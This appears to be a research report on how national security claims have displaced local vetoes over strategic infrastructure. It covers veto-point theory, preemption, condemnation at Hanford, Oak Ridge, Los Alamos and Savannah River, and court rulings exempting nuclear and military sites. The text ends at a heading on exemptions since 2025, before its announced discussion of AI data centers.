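# How national security claims have overridden local vetoes over strategic infrastructure, and what this predicts for frontier AI

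## Local vetoes and how a security claim can remove them

Anyone building a large project in the United States usually needs several others to agree. A farmer may own land on a pipeline's route, a county decides what people may build within its borders, and state agencies issue some of the permits. Each can refuse, which can stop the project or delay it for years, even when the national government backs it.

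Since 1941, federal officials, and companies with their support, have often responded to such refusals with a security claim, meaning a claim that a project must proceed because national defense or survival depends on it. The government has used such claims to take farmland for weapons plants, keep state regulators away from military sites and help companies take land from unwilling owners. But local opposition has still stopped some projects that officials called vital. Officials and companies now make similar claims in support of the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and against state laws on AI models, usually citing competition with China.

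### Veto points

A veto point, a term from the study of lawmaking, is a place in a decision process where one actor's refusal can stop or delay a project. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) used differences in the chain of decisions to explain why doctors had blocked national health insurance in Switzerland but not in France or Sweden. A Swedish government with a secure majority could count on parliament to confirm its plans. French governments of the Fourth Republic had no stable majority, so doctors with friends in parliament could win concessions there. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law after parliament had passed it. The strength of the profession did not explain the outcomes. Swedish doctors had the least success, although they were the scarcest of the three, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959 against 710 in Switzerland,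 and nearly all of them belonged to one association.

Immergut concluded that a veto belongs to a position in the chain of decisions, not to a group. A county of a few thousand people can therefore hold up a project worth billions if the project needs its permit, while a large city next door may have no say. A group can also lose its veto while keeping its members, money and arguments if someone moves the decision elsewhere. Immergut noted that governments and interest groups fight to do this.

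Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, states the same idea more formally. A veto player is anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their wishes, the fewer changes all of them will accept. Tsebelis gives a French example of how to remove one. When a right-wing parliamentary majority tried to govern by ordinance, which required the president's signature, President François Mitterrand refused to sign. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. Tsebelis adds that a player whose wishes lie between those of the other players doesn't affect the result. By the same logic, a government gains nothing by removing a county's veto if the county wanted the project anyway.

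Tsebelis defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is strictly necessary. Few local refusals over construction are that strong, because a higher authority can usually overcome them, though doing so takes time or money. This report therefore uses "local veto" more broadly, to mean a veto point held by a landowner, town, county, tribe, state or Japanese prefecture rather than by the national government.

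| Who can refuse | By what act | How the federal government can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Declines to sell | Take the land and pay for it |
| City or county | Denies zoning approval or a building permit | Own the site itself, or rely on a federal law that displaces the local rule |
| State agency | Withholds a water or coastal permit | Use an override in the permit law, or ask Congress to write one |
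| Voters | Reject a project or its funding at a referendum | Move the decision to a body that the vote does not bind |
| Court | Issues an injunction, an order that halts the work | Appeal, cure the legal defect, or ask Congress to change the law |

A landowner or town that cannot refuse a project may still be able to challenge it in court by finding a law that the builder has broken. Courts are not local bodies, however, and a judge cannot refuse a project merely because it is unwelcome.

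### The Supremacy Clause and preemption

The federal government's advantage over states and towns begins with the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) describes the clause as a choice-of-law rule that determines which law prevails when two conflict but gives the federal government no new power. Only a valid federal law can prevail, so an official cannot override a zoning code just by calling a factory vital to the nation's defense. The official still needs a statute, a regulation authorized by a statute, or some other power that the Constitution grants.

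Preemption occurs when a valid federal law displaces a state or local one. The Supreme Court treats Congress's purpose as decisive, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) sorts cases by how Congress has shown that purpose. In express preemption, the statute explicitly bars state laws on some subject. In implied preemption, courts infer the bar from the statute's structure and aims. They may find that federal rules fill a whole field, as they have for nuclear safety, or that state and federal law conflict. A conflict exists if nobody could obey both laws at once, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. This second kind of conflict, called obstacle preemption, gives judges the most discretion because they must first decide what Congress wanted. For a long time the Supreme Court presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state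 law unless it had made that purpose clear. The Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and in 2016 dropped it for statutes with an express preemption clause.

Supporters of broad preemption argue that national businesses need one set of rules and that federal agencies have the expertise to write them. Opponents answer that states can try out different policies and that voters can more easily hold nearby officials to account. Neither argument is about security, and most preemption has nothing to do with it.

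A related doctrine, intergovernmental immunity, protects the federal government itself. States may not regulate it directly, and they may not treat it or its contractors worse than others. *State and Local Property Law Responses to Federal Actions* (Godar 2026) uses recent fights over immigration detention centers to show that ownership matters a great deal. Courts have repeatedly refused to let towns apply zoning and building codes to federal property. In *Hancock v. Train*, the Supreme Court held that a state cannot bar a federal facility from operating without a state permit unless Congress has clearly allowed it. Private contractors have less protection. In February 2026, a Kansas appeals court let the city of Leavenworth require a private prison company to go through its ordinary permit process before reopening a detention center. However, two federal appeals courts struck down statewide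 bans on private detention centers in California and New Jersey, reasoning that a ban would in effect control the federal government. Two judges dissented, arguing that Congress should have to pass a law to override such a ban. A town therefore usually has more power over a government contractor than over the government itself, and more power to set conditions than to refuse outright.

### Eminent domain and environmental review

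A landowner can normally block a project by refusing to sell. Eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, removes that veto. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which courts normally measure by market value, or what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. An agency first makes an offer, then goes to court if the owner refuses. In that proceeding, called condemnation, the owner can argue that the law does not authorize the taking or that the use is not public, but judges seldom agree. The price is easier to contest. Market value excludes what the land means to a family that has farmed it for generations, so an owner may receive full legal compensation and still lose something they would not have sold at any price. Congress and the states can also delegate the power to private companies.

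Environmental review, by contrast, gives nobody a right to refuse a project. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), a federal agency that plans a major action with significant effects on the environment must study those effects, compare alternatives and publish the result. The agency may still choose a harmful option once it has studied the harm. Opponents get their leverage by suing. If they persuade a judge that the study left out something important, the judge may halt the work until the agency corrects it. A town can use such a suit to delay a project, and some sponsors run out of money or political support during the delay. NEPA covers only federal actions, so it generally does not apply to a private project that needs no federal land, money or permit.

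### Permits with a security exception

State permits are a firmer veto because Congress has made some federal licenses depend on them. Under the Clean Water Act, a company that needs a federal license for work that may discharge into a river or lake must also get a certificate from the state. If the state denies the certificate, the federal agency cannot issue the license.

The Coastal Zone Management Act gives coastal states a similar power, but here Congress wrote the security claim into the procedure. An article in the Environmental Law Reporter (1981) sets out the steps. The applicant certifies that the project is consistent with the state's federally approved coastal plan. The state has six months to agree or object, and silence counts as agreement. If the state objects, the federal agency may not grant the license. The applicant may then appeal to the US Secretary of Commerce, who can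 lift the objection if the project is consistent with the aims of the act or is "necessary in the interest of national security". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Necessary in the interest of national security*, the second ground requires the Secretary to find that a defense or other security interest would be "significantly impaired" if the project could not go forward as proposed.

This standard is demanding as written. A project that merely helps the armed forces would not obviously meet it, and a project that could take another route might not either. But a cabinet secretary makes the decision. In a case reported in the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), the court described the Secretary as a policymaker who balances the national interest against harm to the coast. The Secretary in that case had refused to lift a state commission's objection.

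### How a security claim works

Most laws have no provision this direct, so a security claim has to work through politics. The best-known account of how it does so is the theory of securitization in Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998). These scholars, known as the Copenhagen School, studied what people do when they invoke security rather than what security is. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lays out the parts of the theory. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something, most often the state. If an audience accepts the declaration, the speaker can justify extraordinary measures that normal rules would not allow. The matter then moves at least partly outside ordinary politics, where it was open to debate and subject to the usual procedures.

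On this view, the statement is an act, like a promise, as well as a description of a danger. Wæver argues in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that a state representative who says "security" claims a special right to use whatever means the threat requires. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, so saying that officials securitized a weapons plant does not imply that they lied or that the country did not need the plant.

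A security claim can fail. The Copenhagen School calls it only a "securitizing move" until the audience accepts it. Wæver thought the possibility of failure was essential to the act, because a speaker who declares an emergency and finds no support loses authority. His example is Eastern Europe in 1989, where appeals to the security of the state stopped working even among the ruling elites. Salter (2011), in *When Securitization Fails*, identifies three causes of failure from the original theory: the speaker argues the case badly, the issue is poorly suited to being treated as a security matter, or the audience rejects the claim.

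Nobody knows how often security claims override local vetoes. Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, found that scholars had almost exclusively studied successful attempts to frame an issue as a security threat. He wrote that perhaps most attempts fail, but that nobody has gathered the data. He gave the example of October 2016, when Russian warships sailed down the English Channel and loud alarm in Britain led to very little. Studying only successes makes security claims look more powerful than they are, and so would studying only the dams, bases and pipelines that governments did build.

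Two features of the theory need adjusting before it fits a permit dispute. The first is the idea of an extraordinary measure, which suggests a government that suspends the law. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, points out that democracies rarely do this. They pass a new law, grant emergency powers or use existing emergency legislation for a new purpose, and sometimes they meet a threat with ordinary powers. That description fits American infrastructure well, because the tool is nearly always a statute.

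The other is the audience, which Floyd would drop. She counts a securitization as successful when someone names a threat, the authorities change what they do, and they justify the change by that threat. Her test is easier to apply to old cases, because speeches and orders survive better than evidence of what listeners believed. But it cannot explain why one project got its exemption and another, backed by equally grave speeches, did not. The audience still matters for explaining that difference, and in disputes over local vetoes the audience is seldom the town or the farmer. A security claim usually succeeds by convincing Congress, a judge or a cabinet secretary, any of whom may be able to remove the veto even if its holder remains unconvinced.

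### Displacement and its neighbors

Removing or bypassing a veto point in this way is displacement, which can look much like other ways of overcoming opposition. Suppose a county refuses to rezone land for a missile factory. Officials might persuade the county board by explaining the military need, or pay it with a new road and school money. Opponents might also lose the next county election to the factory's supporters, and the new board might approve the plan. In all three cases the county still decides. It is displacement if the federal government instead buys the land and builds the factory without asking the county, because the board's vote can no longer stop it.

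A local veto has been displaced if a refusal would no longer have counted when the opposition ended. By this test, condemnation displaces an owner's veto even though the owner is paid. So does an act of Congress that preempts a county's rule, because the county loses its power to decide even though its residents had a representative who could vote against the act. Some cases are harder to classify. An owner who sells because the government has threatened condemnation has signed a contract, but not freely. A state that accepts a highway because Washington will pay nine-tenths of the cost could have refused, but few governors would want to defend giving up the money.

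### Four questions for each case

Projects as different as a bomb factory and a data center become easier to compare if one asks the same things about each.

1. What did officials or companies claim? "The war effort needs this site" is a narrower statement than "the nation needs energy", and easier to check. It also matters who spoke, to whom, and whether they spoke before or after the opposition appeared.
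2. Which legal tool did they use? The claim needs a vehicle, such as condemnation, an exemption, a preemptive statute, an emergency order or a condition on federal money. Where the tool requires no showing of military need, the claim may have been decoration, and how much it contributed to the outcome is a separate problem of evidence.
3. Who lost a veto? A project may override the landowners and leave the state's permit power intact, or free a military site from state law while Congress keeps control of the budget.
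4. What did the losers keep? They may have had a right to a fair price, the ability to cause delay, grounds for a later lawsuit, or a vote at the next election. An owner who can still argue about money is in a different position from a town that can still halt construction, and a lawsuit that opens only after the concrete has set may bring damages or a cleanup but rarely the land as it was.

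## Taking land for nuclear weapons plants

The Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, needed large sites away from cities. Between 1942 and 1946 the Army gained control of more than half a million acres for it, mainly at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico. Thousands of people lived on this land, and owners could not stop the project by refusing to sell. Officials told residents that the war effort needed their land but would not say what for.

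### How a declaration of taking works

When the government condemns land, it generally waits for a court to set the price before taking it. Two statutes let federal agencies take the land first. Under the Declaration of Taking Act of 1931, an agency files a signed statement describing the land and deposits its own estimate of the value with the court. The United States then immediately owns the land, and the court sets the final price later. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the armed forces occupy land as soon as they had filed a petition to condemn it, before they held title.

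Congress passed the 1931 act to speed up the construction of public buildings, not for national security. An agency could use it to take land for a courthouse as readily as for a nuclear weapons plant.

The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the atomic bomb project, described in its own history how the Army acquired the land at Oak Ridge. In July 1942 planners asked for a rough valuation of 80,000 acres, which they described as a demolition range. They then cut the site to 56,200 acres, and the War Department ordered the purchase on September 29. Under the department's rules, the Secretary of War decided whether military necessity justified taking land, on the recommendation of the unit that wanted it, and the owners had no part in the decision.

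On October 6, government lawyers petitioned a federal court for the whole site. The judge granted possession that day, effective October 7. Owners could stay until the Army needed their fields, and the judge offered to settle disputes over whether it needed them yet. The Army asked the first owners to leave by November 15 and most of the others by mid-February.

The government took title to the land one farm at a time. Engineers mapped each property, appraisers valued it, and the Secretary of War signed a declaration of taking. The government sent the declaration to the court with a check for the appraised value. An owner could usually withdraw three-quarters of the money at once and still demand more. If the owner and the government could not agree on a price, a jury set the market value and the government paid any shortfall with interest.

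A trial could therefore raise the price paid to the owner but not return the farm. Judges were reluctant to reconsider the choice of site. In *United States v. Carmack* (1946), the Supreme Court let federal officials condemn a city park in Missouri for a post office and customs house, although other sites were available. The Court left open whether judges could intervene if officials acted in bad faith or arbitrarily. The project was civilian, so the Court's deference did not depend on any security claim.

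### Hanford

Hanford was the largest of the wartime seizures. The Army wanted to make plutonium at a remote, thinly populated site with plenty of water and electric power, and it preferred cheap land with few other uses. It found a site in the dry country along the Columbia River. The Manhattan District first considered 1,290 square miles and settled on about 670, or 428,000 acres.

The Army planned to buy only about 127,000 acres of this land outright, for the plant and the workers' town, and to lease 189,000 acres around them. The federal government already owned 71,000 acres. On the remaining 41,000, owners kept their land but accepted restrictions, usually for one dollar per tract. They had to promise to allow no use of the land "that may result in any increase in population". The Army noted that this condition was the subject of much humorous comment in the area.

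Nearly 2,000 owners held land on the site, and the Army estimated that 1,500 people lived there. Most of the land was poor sheep range, but irrigation had made about 49,000 acres fit for farming, and growers around the small towns of White Bluffs, Hanford and Richland produced peaches, cherries, mint and asparagus. State and county governments owned a fifth of the site and, like the farmers, could not refuse to give it up.

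The Secretary of War approved the purchase on February 8, 1943. On February 23, a federal judge, Lewis Schwellenbach, granted the government possession of the land it planned to buy. According to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, residents learned that the government had already acquired their land under its war powers. They had between 30 and 90 days to leave, though the Army let many stay longer because it did not need every field immediately and wanted farmers to harvest that year's crops while food was scarce.

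Some farmers were still tending orchards next to ones the government had already bought, and people began stealing fruit. On July 5 the Army decided that the confusion endangered security and ordered the remaining owners out of the core area on two days' notice. It then brought in federal prisoners to harvest the crops. The order apparently did not clear everyone, because the Nuclear Museum reproduces a later notice telling Paul Bruggemann, a fruit farmer at White Bluffs, to leave by September 30. That notice relied on a military proclamation that had made the area a "Total Exclusion Area", so staying was a violation even if negotiations over the farm were unfinished. Workers also dug up the cemetery at White Bluffs and reburied the dead in Prosser.

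#### The fight over price

The government's first offers came from appraisers at the Federal Land Bank of Spokane, who compared each farm with recent sales nearby. They valued the land as of February 23, in winter, so they counted no growing crops. Farm prices had also been poor during the Depression, which lowered the sale prices they used for comparison. In the Nuclear Museum's *Evicted from the Land*, Annette Heriford recalls that the Army offered her family $1,700 for thirty acres, though the pump alone had cost $895.

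Two irrigation districts, public bodies that supplied the farms with water, helped owners resist. They already had members and lawyers, and one of the lawyers visited the Army's office on March 11, the day after the Army bought its first tract. In April a state agency commissioned its own appraisals for one district, and these were much higher than the Army's. The 1943 harvest was excellent and crop prices rose. The Justice Department, which handled the court cases, decided that any farm not yet sold should be valued as of the day the government actually took it, crops included. The Army had to appraise those farms again, nearly always at a higher figure.

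Secrecy made the dispute worse. The Army would not explain the project, but residents could see the name DuPont, the chemical company building the plant, on the workers' badges. A rumor spread that the government was seizing farms for a private business. The Manhattan District later conceded that a short, harmless statement about a war plant might have prevented this. The District could take the land without convincing the farmers, but jurors from the same communities would decide what the land was worth.

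In the trials that began in October 1943, those jurors awarded sums far above the appraisals, and in a few cases more than the owners' own witnesses had said the land was worth. The Manhattan District blamed bias and poor work by the government's lawyers, but this is the losing side's account. According to the District's figures, the Army settled about 108 tracts a month before the first trial but averaged fewer than seven a month over the next six months, because owners now expected to do better in court.

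General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, found the delay alarming. In *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington*, Groves (1944) reported that the government had bought 683 tracts directly but had made final payment on only 110 of the roughly 1,200 in court. He wanted more judges to speed up the trials. He also asked the Justice Department to arrange for juries to set prices without visiting the land, since a visit could reveal what was being built. A month later the War and Justice departments agreed to pay up to 20 percent above the appraisals on farms, and settlements recovered to about 75 a month.

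The War and Justice Departments then disagreed publicly over the land appraisals. Norman Littell, the assistant attorney general in charge of the Justice Department's Lands Division, had sent an appraiser to sample 80 of the 771 unsettled tracts. In October 1944 he told Judge Schwellenbach in open court that the Army's appraisals contained basic errors, and asked for a halt to new trials while his staff valued the land again. Littell also criticized the juries' awards, but his rejection of the government's own appraisals gave owners a new reason to hold out. The War Department defended its appraisers, citing a check of 140 tracts by two local real estate men whose total came within 3 percent of the original. President Roosevelt removed Littell at the end of November, after Littell had feuded publicly with the attorney general over other matters, and the trials and settlements resumed.

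Higher awards mattered a great deal to families looking for another farm, but they could not make the government reconsider the site. Hanford's first reactor had started up a month before Littell's speech. At the end of 1946, with 237 condemnation cases still open, the Army put the total cost of the land at about $5.1 million, roughly 1.5 percent of the $348 million it had spent on Hanford.

The litigation lasted for years. In July 1943 the government moved to condemn the state's highway easements across the site. In *State of Washington v. United States* (1954), the Ninth Circuit was still considering whether Washington had needed a replacement road. The answer would affect what the federal government owed the state, but the road had already been closed for a decade. The Richland Irrigation District was also still appealing in 1955, when Circuit Judge Orr wrote about its part in the condemnation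 of some 204,000 acres.

#### The Wanapum and the Yakama

Native peoples had fished, hunted and gathered along this part of the Columbia for centuries. The Wanapum, a small group living there, had never signed a treaty with the United States and had no reservation. Under condemnation law the government pays for a legal interest in land, and it did not recognize the Wanapum as holding one, so they could not demand a hearing on price, as a farmer could. The National Park Service reports that the Army gave them permission to fish near White Bluffs in 1943 and withdrew it two years later.

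The treaty the Yakama Nation signed in 1855 reserved its right to fish at its accustomed places and to hunt and gather on open land. The treaty remained in force, but the Army's closure of the site kept Yakama people from exercising those rights there.

### Oak Ridge and the congressional inquiry

Oak Ridge covered far less land than Hanford but displaced more people, nearly 1,000 families according to a 2005 plaque transcribed in the Historical Marker Database. The Manhattan District kept a full record there of what it first thought each farm was worth and what it eventually paid.

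| How the price was settled | Tracts | First appraisal | Amount paid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at or below the appraisal | 506 | $938,000 | $934,000 | −0.4% |
| Agreement above the appraisal | 151 | $481,000 | $641,000 | +33% |
| Jury verdict | 149 | $717,000 | $1,011,000 | +41% |

Owners who held out did much better, though not everyone who settled early could necessarily have gained 41 percent, since people with the worst offers had the most reason to go to trial. Under Tennessee law, a panel of local men called a jury of view could inspect a property and set a price before any trial. For one farm, the Army deposited $8,572, the panel awarded $12,250, and a trial jury then awarded $16,000. The Army stopped using the panels after five cases.

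Even owners whose land was appraised fairly faced higher prices when they bought another farm. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal dam-building agency, had recently bought much of the best farmland in the area, and some families at Oak Ridge had moved there after losing land to the agency. When the Army sent hundreds more households looking for farms at the same time, asking prices jumped for miles around. The government paid owners only what their farms had been worth before the jump.

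Landowners organized, and the Knoxville newspapers supported them. Three members of the House Military Affairs Committee held hearings in Clinton and Kingston in August 1943 at the request of John Jennings, a Tennessee congressman. Owners told the committee members that the appraisals were half the land's true value, that some appraisers had never walked the property with the owners, and that negotiators had misled people into signing. One owner complained that a guard had seized a camera.

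The committee members made ten recommendations, including that the War Department review payments to owners who had accepted too little under pressure, use appraisers who knew the area, and account for the cost of moving to a comparable farm. The Manhattan District accepted very little of this. It said a general review was impracticable because owners would falsely claim coercion. It also said that the Supreme Court did not treat moving costs as part of just compensation, so only Congress could change the rule. Congress did so in 1970 for federal projects in general. The Army had admitted one case of misconduct, and had fired the negotiator and returned the signed agreement. A jury later awarded that owner roughly $2,000 more than the Army had deposited.

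None of the ten recommendations questioned whether the Army should have the land. Unlike the farmers, Congress could have refused to fund the project. But the congressmen used the hearings to argue about prices and manners, and nearly everyone involved treated the military need as settled.

The counties did better over two bridges that they owned and the project needed. They had stopped maintaining the bridges once the Army closed the area. The Army's real estate office objected to paying rent, but Groves overruled it to keep the counties' cooperation. The Army agreed to pay $25,000 for the first year's use of one bridge and $4,000 for the other. It bargained with the counties instead of overriding them, even though it had just taken the surrounding farms.

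The Manhattan District estimated, without exact records, that at least 60 percent of the people whose land it took for Oak Ridge worked there at some point. It never had to ask the court for an eviction order. Patriotism, wages and the knowledge that refusal was useless probably all contributed, but the record does not show how much each mattered.

### Los Alamos

At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the Army faced fewer private owners. About 45,000 of the site's nearly 50,000 acres already belonged to the federal government, and the Department of Agriculture transferred them. Ranchers lost their grazing permits there and received payments per head of livestock. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project History*, the private owners were two dozen homesteaders, a boys' school and one ranch.

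The government paid them very different prices. The school got $225 an acre, including its buildings, and the ranch got $43. Some of the homesteaders, who were nearly all Hispanic, got as little as $7. Most of the homesteaders were poor and spoke little English, so they would have found it hard to hire a lawyer and hold out for a jury trial. The government sent one family's check to an address the family did not know. In 2004, six decades later, Congress approved $10 million for the homesteaders' heirs.

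The nearby San Ildefonso Pueblo, a Native American community, gave land to the project without payment to help the war effort. Its members later said they had expected to get the land back after the war. They began campaigning for its return in the 1960s. In 2005, the pueblo gave up its claim to much of the laboratory's land in exchange for $7 million and the chance to acquire land in a national forest.

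### Ellenton and the Savannah River Plant

The government used the same method after the war. By November 1950, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, President Truman had ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, and American troops were fighting in Korea. That month the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons program, announced that it would build a new plant in South Carolina. DuPont would again build it. The Savannah River Plant needed about 200,000 acres for reactors that would make plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons.

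About 6,000 people had to leave, including the whole population of Ellenton, a small farming and railroad town. They had more time than the farmers at Hanford, and the last of them left in early 1952. They also knew much more about the reason, because the commission had announced the plant publicly, but it did so only after the government had chosen the site, and the town had no vote on it. The Army Corps of Engineers bought the land and could condemn it if owners refused to sell. Owners who thought the price too low could go to court. Many of the people who left were tenant farmers and sharecroppers, a large number of them Black, who owned no land and so had no claim to the payment for it.

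The emergency powers of 1942 had lapsed by then, but the government could still use the 1931 act, which had no expiry date. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorneys Manual* (1953) included declarations of taking in its standing instructions on acquiring land.

Many people in the region supported the plant. Businesses in the nearby cities of Aiken and Augusta expected jobs and customers. Some Ellenton families moved their houses a few miles up the road to found New Ellenton. One resident put up a sign at the edge of the old town, asking why their town had to be destroyed to make a bomb that would destroy someone else's, and adding that the government had picked the best spot in the world.

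## Secrecy and exemption from outside regulation

Owning the land at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Savannah River let the government build what it liked there, but did not by itself determine who could inspect the weapons plants or limit what they released. An ordinary factory has to satisfy state health officials, and its neighbors can sue, but these plants ran for about forty years before states, courts or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gained much authority over their waste.

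Congress laid the basis for this in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the Manhattan Project's plants to the Atomic Energy Commission and made the commission the owner of nearly all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium. The act also created a category of secrets called restricted data, which covered the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even if no official had marked it secret. A county health officer who asked what a plant made, how much and by what process was therefore asking for restricted data.

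The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them, but the commission's own weapons plants needed no license. The commission chose the sites, hired the contractors, wrote the safety rules and checked whether the contractors followed them, so the agency that had to meet production targets also decided how much pollution was acceptable. A joint committee of Congress had access to the secret information and could question the commission, but its members generally pressed for more weapons. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave civilian reactor licensing to a new agency. The weapons plants passed in 1977 to the Department of Energy (DOE), which also regulated itself.

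### Rulings that removed a duty

The first major test of state power over nuclear plants involved a civilian reactor. Northern States Power, a utility, was building it under a federal license at Monticello, Minnesota, on the Mississippi River upstream of Minneapolis. The state's pollution agency set much stricter limits on radioactive releases than the Atomic Energy Commission did. In *Northern States Power v. Minnesota* (1971), a federal appeals court held that only the federal government could regulate radiation from nuclear plants, so the utility no longer had to meet Minnesota's limits, regardless of their merits. The judges relied partly on a 1959 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act that let the commission hand control of some radioactive materials to the states but required it to keep control of reactors. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972 without an opinion.

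California found a way around this. A 1976 state law barred new reactors until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed with the utilities that federal law occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, so California could not ban reactors on safety grounds. But states had long decided whether a utility needed a new power plant and what its customers should pay. California said it was concerned about cost, because a reactor with nowhere to send its used fuel might have to shut down unexpectedly at customers' expense. The Court accepted this explanation, declined to look for a hidden motive, and upheld the law.

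Neither decision depended on a security claim. In both, the judges decided how Congress had divided power over a civilian industry. California's approach could not block a weapons plant, because states do not regulate the need for plutonium or its price. *Hancock v. Train* also protected the federal government's plants from state permit rules that Congress had not clearly allowed.

In *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act also did not cover the nuclear materials that Congress had placed under the Atomic Energy Commission. A Colorado group had wanted EPA to limit radioactive discharges from a civilian reactor and from Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons.

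### Duties without a remedy

In three cases about the Navy, the Supreme Court left a legal duty standing but refused what opponents needed to enforce it.

In the late 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered ammunition magazines at West Loch, on Oahu, Hawaii. They could hold nuclear weapons, but Navy rules forbade officials to confirm or deny that they did. A short assessment found no significant effect on the environment, so the Navy did not prepare the full study that NEPA requires for projects with such effects. Catholic Action of Hawaii and another peace group sued in March 1978, arguing that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident so close to three air facilities. An appeals court proposed a compromise in which the Navy would publish a "hypothetical" study of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch without admitting that it stored any.

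The Supreme Court rejected this in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that NEPA's disclosure rules follow the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified material. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, it had to study the hazards, but it could keep the study secret. The magazines' capacity to hold such weapons did not prove that the Navy had proposed to put any there, and the opponents could not prove it because that information was classified. Whether the Navy had complied with NEPA was therefore "beyond judicial scrutiny in this case". Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the opinion understated the Navy's duties. He stressed that the military must study secret projects too, and must publish whatever parts are not classified.

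Opponents of the Navy's bombing practice on Vieques, an island in Puerto Rico, proved that it violated the law but could not get a court to stop it. Some of the bombs fell into the sea, and a district judge found that this required a Clean Water Act permit, which the Navy did not have. He ordered the Navy to apply for one but let the bombing continue, because he found little harm to the water and thought a halt would damage military readiness. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Supreme Court held that he had the discretion to do so. Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, objected that Congress had already decided the matter by forbidding discharges without a permit and letting the president grant exceptions. The bombing continued until political protest ended it in 2003.

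*Winter v. NRDC* (2008) concerned 14 Navy training exercises off Southern California. The ships used sonar, which detects submarines with loud pulses of sound. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the sound injured whales and that the Navy should have completed a full NEPA study first. A district judge thought the group would probably win, but she let the exercises proceed with restrictions, including a requirement that ships turn off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. President George W. Bush then exempted the exercises from the Coastal Zone Management Act. NEPA has no such exemption, so the White House's environmental office tried to approve substitute arrangements for the study, arguing that the judge's order had created an emergency. The lower courts rejected this argument.

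The Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. He concluded that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any such harm even if NRDC had shown it, and he gave great weight to senior officers' statements about that need. The Court never decided whether the Navy had violated NEPA. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that the Navy planned to publish its full study after the exercises were over, when the public could no longer influence them.

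When a court refuses to stop a project, opponents who wanted it stopped can be as badly off as if the law did not apply. But a legal duty that remains in force still has some value. At Vieques the Navy had to seek a permit, and in the sonar case it kept to the restrictions it had not challenged. In both cases it also had to persuade a judge that stopping or changing the training would do real damage. At West Loch it had to show only that the information was classified, not that it had any military need for the site.

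### Presidential exemptions

After *Hancock v. Train*, Congress gave states the clear permission the Court had asked for. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste, requires federal facilities to follow federal, state and local rules as a private company would. In 1977 Congress amended the clean air and clean water laws to similar effect. All three laws let the president exempt a facility when this is "in the paramount interest of the United States". Exemptions generally last one year, but the president can renew them. The reason does not have to be military. In 1980, for example, President Jimmy Carter exempted Fort Allen, an Army post in Puerto Rico where he planned to house refugees, from RCRA and other environmental laws.

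#### Groom Lake

The Air Force runs a secret base near Groom Lake, Nevada, commonly called Area 51. Former workers and their families said the Air Force had burned hazardous waste there in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that the fumes had caused cancers, rashes and breathing problems. In 1994 they brought two suits under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), one against the Air Force over its handling of waste and one against EPA for failing to inspect the base.

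The Air Force responded by invoking the state secrets privilege, a rule of evidence that lets the government withhold military secrets in court. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the privilege for ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". She argued that harmless-looking facts could expose a secret if someone pieced enough of them together. The Air Force would not say whether the base had hazardous waste. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of this suit in *Kasza v. Browner* (Rymer, 1998). After reading the Air Force's classified explanations in private, the judges held that the subject of the case was itself a state secret. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, as the press-freedom group RCFP reported in *High court won’t review “state secrets” privilege in ‘Area 51’ case* (1998).

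The suit against EPA achieved more. After the workers filed it, EPA inspected the base, the Air Force completed an inventory of its waste, and Nevada officials with security clearances gained access to the inspection report. The trial judge then ruled that EPA also had to publish the results, because RCRA made no exception for classified information. He gave the government time to seek a presidential exemption, and President Bill Clinton signed one on September 29, 1995. It covered only rules that would require releasing classified information about the base, so the rules on storing and disposing of waste still applied. Clinton renewed the exemption in 1996, and President Bush was still renewing it in 2003.

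The workers had argued that the exemption should replace the privilege, since Congress had entrusted the decision to the president personally. Rymer held that the government could use both. The exemption was narrow, and a president had to renew it every year. The privilege required only a department head's claim and a judge's agreement, and it ended the workers' case against the Air Force.

#### Exemptions since 2025

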